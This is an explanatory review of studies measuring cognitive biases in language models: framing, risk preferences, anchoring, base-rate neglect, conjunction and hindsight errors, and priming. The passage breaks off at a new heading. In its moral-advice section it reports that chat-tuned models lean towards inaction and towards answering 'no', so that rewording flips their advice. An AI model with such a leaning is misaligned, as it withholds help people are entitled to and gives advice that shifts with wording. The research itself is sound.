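Changing a choice when the wording changes is an error only if both wordings give the reader the same information, and in ordinary speech they often don't. A surgeon who says that 10% of patients die may be hinting that the operation is a bad idea, while one who says that 90% survive may be recommending it. A patient can reasonably take the hint. A model trained on human writing could have learned the same connection between people's wording and their opinions.

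Wording can also leave facts out. "200 people will be saved" omits what happens to the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. Likewise, "400 people will die" could mean at least 400. On those readings, the sure option is better in the gain version than in the loss version, so a reader could reasonably choose it in the first but not the second.

Changing the format of a question can also change the evidence it provides. Ge and colleagues also compared stated probabilities with lists of past results, and conversational models chose very differently between the two. In their example, one version gives a 70% chance of $100, and the other shows 15 wins in 20 draws. That is a 75% win rate, and a reader can't be sure of the true chance from only 20 draws, so a different choice could be a sensible response to different evidence.

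Researchers can deal with most of this in the design:

- State both halves of every outcome in both versions ("200 people are saved and 400 die"), and change only which half comes first.
- Say that a computer picked the wording at random, so that it doesn't hint at anyone's opinion.
- Ask in separate prompts how many people live and die under each option. If the model gives the same numbers for both versions, a misreading is unlikely to explain the shift.

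A gap that survives these changes is much better evidence of a bias, but one that disappears is harder to interpret because stating the full facts also weakens the frame. When Zhang and colleagues had the probabilities restated in a standard form, the share of recommendations that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This confirms that the way the probabilities were expressed caused most of the changes in recommendations, but it doesn't show that those changes were unreasonable.

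### Choices and beliefs about money

A gamble with stated amounts is harder to misread. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, by the economists Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin, uses two questions from Kahneman and Tversky. In the first, you have been given $1,000 and choose between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the second, you have been given $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both questions, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain in the first question and gamble in the second.

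The economists asked twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta this question, along with five others about preferences and ten about beliefs. From each company they chose a large advanced model, a smaller version of it and a predecessor. They asked their main models each question 100 times and sorted the answers into rational, human-like and other.

Counts for individual models show that answers to preference questions became more human-like, while answers to belief questions became more rational. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

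Two tasks closer to real investing fitted this pattern. In the first, the models forecast a series in which each value depended partly on the one before. The smaller models expected highs and lows to last longer than they would, while the larger models were nearly correct. In the second, the models saw a stock's price chart and decided how much to invest. The larger models were more swayed by the visually striking parts of the chart, as people are.

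The economists suspect that RLHF makes preferences more human-like, and that more training data and computing power help models find the correct answer to a statistical question. They didn't test either idea.

The scoring has weaknesses too. In the example prompt in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, the sure option is B in both questions, and choosing B twice counts as rational, so a model that tends to choose B whatever the question would also count as rational. A model that chose the gamble both times would fall under "other", although it would be just as consistent. The prompt also contains both questions, with an instruction to treat them separately, so a model could detect that they match.

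The one correction that worked was to tell the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, which means weighing the value of each outcome by its probability. This made answers modestly more rational on both kinds of question. Adding further useful information to the instruction did not reduce the biases.

All twelve models are old, and not every newer kind of model has followed the trend towards human-like preferences. In experiments by Ge and colleagues, the choices of advanced reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that maximises its expected payoff, compared with only 0.14 for people's choices.

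### Doing nothing and saying "no"

Moral questions raise two further problems, because rewording them can change which option requires action and which option "yes" stands for. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The table shows how a model with each of three tendencies would answer two questions about this situation.

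| Tendency | "Do you leave the meeting to help?" | "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers to help | Yes | No |
| Prefers to do nothing | No | Yes |
| Prefers to say "no" | No | No |

Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, and yes-no bias is a preference for the word "yes" or the word "no". Someone who asks only the first question can't tell them apart.

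Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) measured both in four studies, reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, writes that the first study compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 people from a representative US sample. The 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, set the greater good against a moral rule. The nine collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought, set the greater good against self-interest.

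The models were more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, they endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Considering both cases helps separate a preference for inaction from a concern for rules, since acting also means breaking a rule in many famous dilemmas.

404 Media reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job you hate that helps many people.

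In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. They found the omission bias again. Most of the models also leaned towards "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named GPT-4o as the exception and reported 490 people.

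The third study found both biases again in everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", with 491 people for comparison. According to 404 Media, switching between asking about doing something and asking about not doing it changed answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

Yes-no bias makes a model's answers inconsistent, since answering "no" to both questions about the roommate rejects the only two options. Preferring inaction, as in omission bias, is not inconsistent, and many people believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The evidence of bias here is that the models prefer inaction more strongly than people do. The studies did not test whether anyone follows the models' advice.

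In their final study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had strong omission and yes-no biases. The pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably came from chatbot training, at least in this model family, though the comparison can't show which part of that training caused them.

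### Separating the word from the verdict

The yes-no bias combines the effects of the word itself, its place in the list of options, where "yes" often comes first, and whether it affirms what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these effects in ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

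Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. The basic measure, $d$, is how often the model endorses the action when that means saying "yes", minus how often it does so when that means saying "no". Huang measured this with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first, then calculated

$$\text{word} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}}{2}, \qquad \text{position} = \frac{d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}}{2}$$

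For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, $d$ was −0.91 with "yes" first. The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, so $d$ was still about −0.49 with "no" first. The model therefore had a strong bias toward the word "no" and a smaller bias toward the last option. These estimates are less secure than most of the others because unreadable answers left part of the design incomplete.

The calculation can't distinguish a bias towards the word "yes" from a bias towards affirming the question, so Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no yes-no bias in the ordinary test ($d$ = −0.08). With neutral labels, however, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming the question, whether that meant approving of the action or opposing it. A bias towards the word "no" could have hidden this in the ordinary test. Claude Sonnet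 5 also leaned towards affirming, so not all newer models share the tendency to say "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in models from 2024.

These effects were largest in dilemmas where a model had no clear preference. When it did have one, it usually made the same decision in both versions of the question. A test made up of easy moral questions can therefore make a biased model look unbiased.

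In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the maximum reasoning setting nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect in place. A low setting often had no effect because the model produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls. Researchers who compare reasoning settings should report how much reasoning the model actually did.

Huang instead dropped the answer options. The model wrote its decision in its own words, and a second model acted as a judge, recording which course the first had chosen. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite choices. The results also correlated well with numerical ratings of each course (median correlation 0.87), which is some evidence that the method measures a stable preference. Between 1% and 2% of the answers did not clearly commit to a course, and requiring a "yes" or "no" would have turned those into decisions.

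## Testing estimates and probability judgements

If a model answers with a number instead of a choice, researchers can measure how far the answer moves when the prompt changes, and often how far it is from the truth. Psychologists have used numerical tasks to study four judgement biases: anchoring, base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to how common something is), the conjunction fallacy (rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone) and hindsight bias (overestimating how predictable an outcome was once it is known).

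*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), a preprint from November, tested recent models on all four. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the small Qwen3-8B without reasoning, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting. Before collecting the main data, Jhang published the hypotheses, the scoring rules and the smallest effects that would matter, such as 0.10 on the anchoring score and 5 percentage points on the hindsight and conjunction tasks. Jhang also ran pilots and dropped tests that could not be informative, for example because a model already made almost no errors.

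### Anchoring

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) turned the two steps of the wheel-of-fortune experiment into text. The first question is whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and the second is how many there are. In a one-step version, the prompt mentions that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then asks for the weight of a pelican. An irrelevant number should not change the estimate, so answers are judged by their consistency.

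The usual score, the anchoring index, divides the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors. It is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far as the anchors do. Huang and colleagues put the typical human score at 0.4 to 0.6. Jhang calculates the index with natural logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln(\text{high-anchor estimate}) - \ln(\text{low-anchor estimate})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

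Jhang multiplies the true value by 1.5 to get the high anchor and divides it by 1.5 to get the low one. If the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. If a model then estimates 330 after the high anchor and 270 after the low one, the index is ln(330/270) ÷ ln(450/200) = 0.201/0.811, or about 0.25.

The ordinary index gives almost the same result here, 60/250 or 0.24. The two differ when the estimates are far from the anchors. Estimates of 3,300 and 2,700 have the same ratio as 330 and 270, so the logarithmic index stays at 0.25, while the ordinary one rises to 2.4. The logarithmic index keeps a few wild guesses from dominating the average, but it doesn't show how wrong they are, so a researcher should report accuracy separately.

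A low anchoring score may only mean that the model knew the answer. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models stood in for human survey respondents and answered an anchoring question about the height of the tallest redwood. People's average estimate was 166 feet after a low anchor and 839 feet after a high one. The averages for gpt-oss-120b were 366 and 381 feet. The tallest known redwood is about 380 feet, so the model had probably learned its height. Because the model's estimates were more accurate than people's, it was a poor substitute for human respondents on this question.

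Jhang had the same problem and dropped the anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings because they could answer too many of the questions correctly. Asking about invented quantities is one way to avoid this.

An anchor can also be useful information, so Jhang presented the same number either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source. A model should ignore the random number but may reasonably use the reference figure. With the random number, the average index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b. For Qwen3-8B it was 0.946, meaning its estimates moved almost as far as the anchors.

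### Do better models anchor less?

Earlier studies disagree about whether more capable models show less anchoring. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and in reasoning models. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, also found less anchoring in reasoning models. However, Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, reported that it persisted in the stronger GPT models.

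| Study | Anchor | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A number to compare with, or an irrelevant number | 11, from very small models to DeepSeek-R1 | Anchoring on 22% to 61% of questions, least in reasoning models |
| Takenami and colleagues | A seller's high opening price | GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, o1, QwQ | Reasoning models less affected |
| Lou and Sun | Recent highs and lows, or other people's predictions | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Stronger models consistently affected |

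On the comparison questions used by Huang and colleagues, the average index was 0.618 for the small Llama-3.2-1B, 0.340 for GPT-4o and 0.278 for DeepSeek-R1. They ignored the sign of the index, so a shift away from the anchor counted as much as a shift towards it. Small models give erratic answers, so part of their higher score may be noise. The advantage of reasoning was less clear when the number was irrelevant, as DeepSeek-R1 showed an effect on 15% of those questions and GPT-4o on 12.8%.

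Takenami and colleagues had models bargain over 161 items from an online marketplace, twice for each item. They scored the buyer 1 for paying its target price and 0 for paying the highest price it should accept. When the seller was told to open with a high price, the average score of GPT-4o buyers fell from −0.04 to −0.41 and that of Llama 3 buyers from 0.42 to −0.21. Warning the buyer about the tactic recovered only part of the loss. But an opening price is also evidence of what the seller will accept, and a seller told to open high may also bargain harder later, so the drop measures weak bargaining as well as anchoring.

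Relevance is an even bigger problem in Lou and Sun's study, which used forecasting questions from a prediction game. One question asked for Tesla's share price the following Tuesday. Every prompt gave the price from the previous Tuesday. One treatment prompt added that day's low as a hint, and the other added that day's high. In all but 11 of 162 comparisons, the forecasts differed in the same direction as the hints. A human forecaster might well use such hints too, so the shift isn't clearly an error.

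Repetition may also have made the stronger models look more consistently biased. Without the extra hints, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave almost exactly the same answer all 30 times in 78 of 108 cases. Thirty nearly identical answers provide little more evidence than one, but they can make a trivial difference statistically significant.

The three results may be compatible if anchoring depends on how confident a model is. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confident, even if they were wrong, but shifted when they were unsure, even if they were accurate. Better models are confident about more facts, but next week's share price is uncertain for any model. This would explain why better models anchor less on factual questions but still shift on forecasts. Size and reasoning are unlikely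 to be the whole explanation, since *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that the effect of an anchor on answer probabilities varied substantially among six open models.

### Base-rate neglect

The puzzle of the engineers and lawyers is one test of base-rate neglect. Another asks what a positive test result means. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Many people think that someone who tests positive probably has the disease. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

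$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.009}{0.108} \approx 8.33\%$$

The same calculation is easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, and 990 of them test positive. So 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive have the disease, which is again 8.33%. People do better with this version, but it also requires less calculation, so the improvement doesn't prove that they understand counts better than percentages.

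Jhang gave models problems of this kind in both formats, with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. For the test above, the correct answers are 8.33%, 50% and 79.41%. To score how much weight a model gives the base rate, Jhang converted the answers and the base rates to log odds. In that form, Bayes' rule is a simple addition:

$$\ln(\text{odds after the test}) = \ln(\text{odds before the test}) + \ln\left(\frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}\right)$$

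The last term doesn't depend on the base rate, so the correct answers lie on a line with a slope of 1. A model that always answers 90% has a slope of 0. But a slope of 1 doesn't guarantee correct answers. A model that multiplies the odds by 3 after a positive result, when the correct factor is 9, still has a slope of 1, but it answers about 2.9% instead of 8.33%. Jhang therefore also measured the average distance from the correct answer, which is about 44 points for a model that always answers 90%.

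All six setups had slopes near 1 and small errors when they gave a single estimate, which left almost no base-rate neglect to study. These prompts stated the numbers clearly. In a later experiment, Jhang put the numbers into short stories and tested a partly different group of models. The average error on the usual 0–100 scale was 0.32 points for gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before answering. Among models that answered without reasoning, it was 6.42 points for Gemma 4 26B, 19.40 for GPT-4o-mini, 23.77 for Nemotron 3.5 and 32.88 for Qwen3-8B.

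Qwen3-8B therefore did well on the clearly presented problems and badly on the stories. The stories may not be the only reason for the difference, because the earlier prompts let the model write out its working before the final line. Each average also comes from only 32 answers, one for each combination of eight stories and four ways of asking for the estimate.

### The conjunction fallacy

The Linda puzzle rests on the rule that the probability of A and B cannot exceed the probability of B alone. Jhang wrote new character sketches to replace Linda's. In one, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide and keeps a list of the birds he sees. The model estimates the probability that he belongs to a birdwatching club (A), that he drives a long-haul truck (B), that both are true, and that at least one is true.

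Jhang's score is P(A and B) − P(B), so an average above zero indicates the fallacy. But an average can mislead, as Costello and Watts point out in *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), a paper on human probability judgement. Suppose nine answers put the conjunction 2 points below B and the tenth puts it 30 points above. The average is +1.2, although only one answer commits the fallacy. If instead six answers put the conjunction 1 point above B and four put it 10 points below, the average is −3.4, although most answers commit the fallacy. A researcher should report both the average and the share of answers that commit the fallacy.

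None of Jhang's tests confirmed the fallacy on average. In four setups, the score was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher when a model rated the statements in separate prompts than when it rated them together. Rating them together makes the rule easier to notice, but it also puts all the model's numbers in one answer, so the comparison can't show which of these differences lowered the score.

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, counted violations directly. They used data from Americans who had estimated, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, the chances that Trump or Biden would win various states and combinations of states. GPT-5 answered the same 78 questions 553 times, each time in the role of a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one participant. For each conjunction, the score was

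$$\max\{P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A),\, 0\} + \max\{P(A \text{ and } B) - P(B),\, 0\}$$

If A is rated 70% likely, B 20% and both together 30%, the score is 10 points, because the conjunction is rated 10 points above B and not above A. People rated the conjunction above at least one of its parts in 58.5% of their conjunction judgements, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. In 37% of the human violations, the conjunction was rated above both parts, compared with 0.5% of GPT-5's. GPT-5's estimates for Trump and Biden winning the same state also added up to almost exactly 100%, while people's totals were off by about 25 points on average.

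GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, which makes consistency easier, and it had the further advantage of being trained after the election. However, it didn't simply repeat the result, since it gave Trump the better chance in Georgia, which Biden won. The 553 runs are also not equivalent to 553 people, because they all came from one model and the assigned roles made little difference.

Even so, this is a large change from older models. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, chose the conjunction in 18 of 20 trials, while 10 of 20 people did. At least one newer model still shows the fallacy. When gpt-oss-120b stood in for survey respondents in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, its average likelihood rating was 3.50 for Linda as a feminist bank teller and 2.27 for Linda as a bank teller.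 People's averages were 3.38 and 2.43. GPT-5 was also playing human roles, so role-play alone doesn't explain the difference, but the fame of the Linda problem might.

### Hindsight bias

In a hindsight experiment, people learn how something turned out and then estimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. Their estimates tend to be too high. Jhang's version used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one prompt, the model estimates how likely an outcome is. In another, it is told that the outcome happened but has to judge the likelihood from the situation alone.

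No formula gives the right probability for an everyday event, so the standard is again consistency. The score is the average change across the two outcomes:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h_1 - f_1) + (h_2 - f_2)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the estimate made without knowing the outcome and $h$ is the estimate made knowing it. If learning the outcome raises one estimate from 60% to 70% and another from 30% to 34%, the score is 7 points.

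A positive score would indicate hindsight bias in the direction seen in humans, but the score was negative in all four setups that Jhang tested for it. It averaged −1.94 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash at the low reasoning setting and −3.97 at the high one. The models may have overcorrected when told to ignore the outcome. Removing that instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5, but by only 0.85 in Gemini at the high setting, which would leave Gemini's score at about −3. The situations also came from a public dataset, so a model may have known the usual outcome before the prompt revealed it. Jhang cites a 2026 study of clinical timelines in which models' judgements shifted in the same direction as humans' do.

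### Asking for several estimates

The average of several guesses by the same person can be more accurate than a single guess. Jhang mainly asked whether a similar method would reduce bias in models. In the new format, a model gives five estimates, each weighted by how likely it is to be right, and the weighted average becomes the answer. When asked for a single estimate of the probability that Tomasz drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. Its five estimates were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which give a weighted average of 1.925%.

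After the pilot runs, 45 tests remained, including some on the preference for defaults and existing arrangements. Jhang confirmed a directional difference in 11 of them. These results can't be read as 11 biases out of a possible 45, because half of the original hypotheses were about the effect of the new format. There may also have been differences in the other 34 tests that Jhang did not confirm.

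Only one of the 11 effects was clearly larger than the threshold Jhang had set, and it was an increase in error. It came from prompts that said an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. On these prompts, gpt-oss-120b's error was 10.68 points higher with five weighted estimates than with one. The same format reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4.19 points. The effect on anchoring also differed between models. The index fell from 0.946 to 0.338 in Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.039 to 0.197 in gpt-oss-120b.

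Jhang then preregistered an experiment on Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 and Spark X2.6. The experiment used base-rate problems and a framing task in which the model combined the success rates of two groups. One version of the task stated the rates as successes and the other as failures, but both had the same right answer. The table gives the average results in percentage points.

| Measure | One estimate | Written arithmetic first | Several estimates, no weights | Several estimates with weights |
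|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on base-rate problems | 5.05 | 0.76 | 7.75 | 10.51 |
| Error on framing problems | 7.89 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 2.13 |
| Gap between the two wordings | 9.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 4.04 |

Asking for several estimates with weights made all three measures worse than asking for the estimates alone, by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points. When Jhang averaged the estimates from the weighted format with and without their weights, the errors differed by less than 0.1 point, so the decline came from changes in the estimates themselves rather than from the averaging.

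The weighted format raised the error on base-rate problems by 5.46 points and lowered it on framing problems by 5.76 points, compared with asking for a single estimate. Most of that improvement came from Gemma, and without Gemma the average error rose. The experiment also had only 12 base-rate problems and 8 framing problems. Written arithmetic, one of several other prompting methods, nearly eliminated the errors on both types of problem.

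### Mistakes that people don't make

The negative hindsight scores suggest that models don't simply copy human errors, and so do the mistakes that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in older models. They ran each of twelve tasks ten times on models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, and classified each answer by whether it was correct and whether it resembled a human one.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that GPT-4 gave a correct answer with sound reasoning 69.2% of the time. GPT-3.5 made human-like mistakes more often than the other models, but in only 21.7% of its answers, while 44.1% were wrong in other ways. On the Monty Hall problem, where a contestant may switch doors after the host reveals a goat, the smallest Llama 2 model wrote that staying would lose and switching would win, then concluded that the choice didn't matter. The same model could also solve a task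 on one attempt and reason illogically on the next.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on 383 reasoning problems and found that the more capable models made a larger share of their errors in the way that a theory of human reasoning predicts. A more capable model may still make fewer human-like errors in total. These could both be true if weaker models fail in many haphazard ways and stronger ones fail mainly on problems that also mislead people.

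### Applying Bayes' rule and condemning it

Vitali and Banaji tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, with a procedure that Cao et al. (2018) had used on people. Each model read about a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant, and estimated the chance that the man was the pilot. It then learned that one of them had spoken to air traffic control, and estimated again. The new estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from the model's own figures, but both models condemned a person for reasoning by the same rule.

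After some unrelated questions, the model read about another man and woman, who had both performed surgery. "Person X" said that the man was more likely to be a doctor. The model rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this Bayesian hypocrisy.

Whether it is hypocrisy depends on how many nurses perform surgery. Suppose that before anyone mentions surgery, the man has a 73% chance of being the doctor and the woman has a 27% chance. Suppose also that 90% of doctors and 1% of nurses perform surgery. If each has performed surgery, the probability of being a doctor rises to 99.6% for the man and 97.1% for the woman, so Person X is right, but by a small margin. If no nurse performs surgery, both probabilities are 100% and Person X is wrong.

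In an earlier experiment by Vitali and Banaji, the models estimated in at least 99% of their answers that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. The low accuracy ratings are consistent with that estimate.

Their tests with other jobs are harder to explain this way. The models also condemned Person X for saying that a man who pours concrete is more likely to be a construction worker than a woman who does the same. Many people who pour concrete do other work, so the base rate is relevant. Human participants did not significantly condemn this statement. But the models made no probability estimates of their own in these tests, so they might not have applied the rule they objected to.

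## Testing whether earlier text primes a later answer

Earlier words, sentences and whole conversations can shift an answer, just as numbers can. Psychologists call this effect priming.

### Priming in people

The standard experiment is the lexical decision task. A person sees a word (the prime) and then a string of letters (the target), and decides as quickly as possible whether the target is a real word. People recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "doctrine". Those two primes look alike, so the difference probably comes from their meanings.

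Psychologists treat the result as evidence about memory because the task includes no questions about meaning. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (Abramski, Improta and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual explanation, in which memory is a network of linked concepts. Seeing "doctor" activates that concept, and the activation spreads to its neighbours, fading as it goes. "Nurse" is then already partly active, so people recognise it faster. Reaction times can therefore show which concepts people associate without anyone asking them.

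### Why models need extra controls

A language model calculates the probability of each token from all the text before it. "Nurse" is more likely after "doctor" because writers often use the two words together, and a model that ignored this would predict text badly. If earlier text changes a model's answer, that alone shows only that the model is working as designed. Four controls make the result more informative:

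- **An irrelevant prime.** Adding any word changes the prompt, so the researcher should compare "doctor" with "doctrine" and not only with a blank.
- **A matched neutral prime.** This has the same length, format and position as the real prime but lacks the content under test.
- **Varied distance.** The researcher puts different amounts of unrelated text between the prime and the question to see how quickly the effect fades.
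- **A standard that says the prime should not matter.** "Nurse" is a word whatever comes before it. If the earlier text says that a patient is allergic to penicillin, on the other hand, the later answer should change.

In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) used several of these controls to study sentence structure. Seven small base models completed openings such as "The student sent the" after no prime, a prime with some other structure, or a prime such as "gave a toy to a man". The models reused the prime's structure more often than they produced it without a prime, even when the two sentences shared almost no vocabulary. Repeating a noun from the prime strengthened the effect. The exact effect sizes are uncertain because a program labelled most of the completions. For one model, human annotators agreed with only half of the program's labels for the "to a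 man" structure.

### Turning reaction times into text

A model's response time depends on the length of the text, not on the difficulty of the question. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, therefore replaced reaction time with confidence in the right answer:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

The researchers asked GPT-3 whether a sequence of letters could form a word. This was too easy for GPT-3, so they put 5, 10 or 15 spaces between the letters. They used 300 target words, each with a related and an unrelated prime, and presented the primes in three ways. They calculated GPT-3's confidence by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so probabilities of 0.6 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no" gave a confidence of 0.75. The table shows the range of average confidence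 for words of four, five and six letters.

| Presentation of the prime | Unrelated prime | Related prime |
|---|---|---|
| In a sentence saying that it is a word | 56–66% | 76–81% |
| As the answer to an earlier question | 78–81% | 85% |
| Alone, followed by a full stop | 78–79% | 74–78% |

A related prime raised confidence in the first two formats but not in the third. Shaki and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have given little weight to a word that seemed out of context. They also point out that related words follow each other more often in text, which would explain the effect without anything like human memory.

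The significance tests counted six punctuation variants of each prompt as separate observations, which overstates the precision of the results. The differences of 15 to 20 points in the sentence format are probably large enough to remain significant under a stricter test, but the differences of about 4 points for longer words in the question format are less likely to.

Shaki and colleagues also adapted other reaction-time tasks for GPT-3. People compare the sizes of two animals faster when the larger animal's name is in larger type. The researchers used capital letters instead of larger type. In one set of animals, GPT-3's confidence was 74% when the larger animal's name was in capitals and 67% when the smaller animal's name was. With numbers, the effect reversed when the question asked which was "less" or "greater" instead of "smaller" or "larger". The method also works on any newer model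 whose answer probabilities researchers can read.

### Simulating priming in a network of words

Abramski, Improta and colleagues built a network from each model's word associations and simulated priming inside it. They gave Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku the cue words from a large human study and asked for the first three words that came to mind, 100 times per cue. After cleaning the data, they had more than three million responses from each model, covering the same 11,545 cues as the human data.

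They then linked cues to responses. If "cat" came up 20 times in response to "dog", the link had a strength of 20. To simulate a prime, a program activates one word. At each step, the word keeps half its activation and the rest spreads to linked words in proportion to the strength of the links. Suppose "dog" starts with 100 units and has links of 20 to "cat" and 5 to "bone". After one step, "dog" has 50 units, "cat" has 40 and "bone" has 10.

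The researchers tested 50 target words from human lexical decision experiments. Related primes activated the targets more than unrelated primes did in all four networks, with effect sizes of 0.870 for people and 0.859 to 0.869 for the models. But with 50 pairs, 0.870 is the highest value this measure can take, so the test was too easy to reveal differences between the networks. Higher activation also correlated with faster human reactions (−0.61 to −0.66), though part of that correlation comes from the difference between related and unrelated pairs.

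This method gives the model each cue in its own prompt and simulates spreading activation in a separate program, so no prompt contains a prime followed by a target. The simulation measures which words the model associates with each other, but it can't show how an earlier sentence affects a later answer.

### Doctor and nurse

The same simulation can test for a stereotype by comparing stereotypical pairs (man–doctor and woman–nurse) with reversed pairs (woman–doctor and man–nurse). *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (Abramski, Rossetti and Stella, 2025) illustrates this with a network in which "doctor" has a final activation of 0.3 after "man" and 0.2 after "woman".

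This difference could arise because "man" has stronger links to every occupation. Adding "nurse" deals with that problem. If $A$ is the activation of the second word after the first, the score is

$$\left[A(\text{man, doctor}) - A(\text{woman, doctor})\right] + \left[A(\text{woman, nurse}) - A(\text{man, nurse})\right]$$

If "nurse" also has an activation of 0.3 after "man" and 0.2 after "woman", the score is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, and there is no stereotype. If it instead has 0.1 after "man" and 0.3 after "woman", the score is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A positive score counts as an effect if it holds across many occupations and several pairs of words for men and women. A researcher could also use the formula with Shaki and colleagues' method, replacing activation with the model's confidence that "n u r s e" is a word.

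*The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024), an earlier version of the paper on the networks, gives results for 50 adjectives and five pairs of primes, such as "mother" and "father". In the table, a higher effect size means a stronger stereotype.

| Adjectives | People | Mistral | Llama 3 | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female, such as "gentle" | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
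| Stereotypically male, such as "forceful" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

All four networks contain the stereotypes, but scoring choices can affect such results. When Abramski, Rossetti and Stella measured emotions towards US political parties, two common ways of rescaling the activations gave different answers. They chose the one that better fitted a theory of emotion, a decision that is safer to make before seeing the data. A model with strong associations also won't necessarily treat people unfairly, which is a problem for association tests in general.

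### When the user's message is biased

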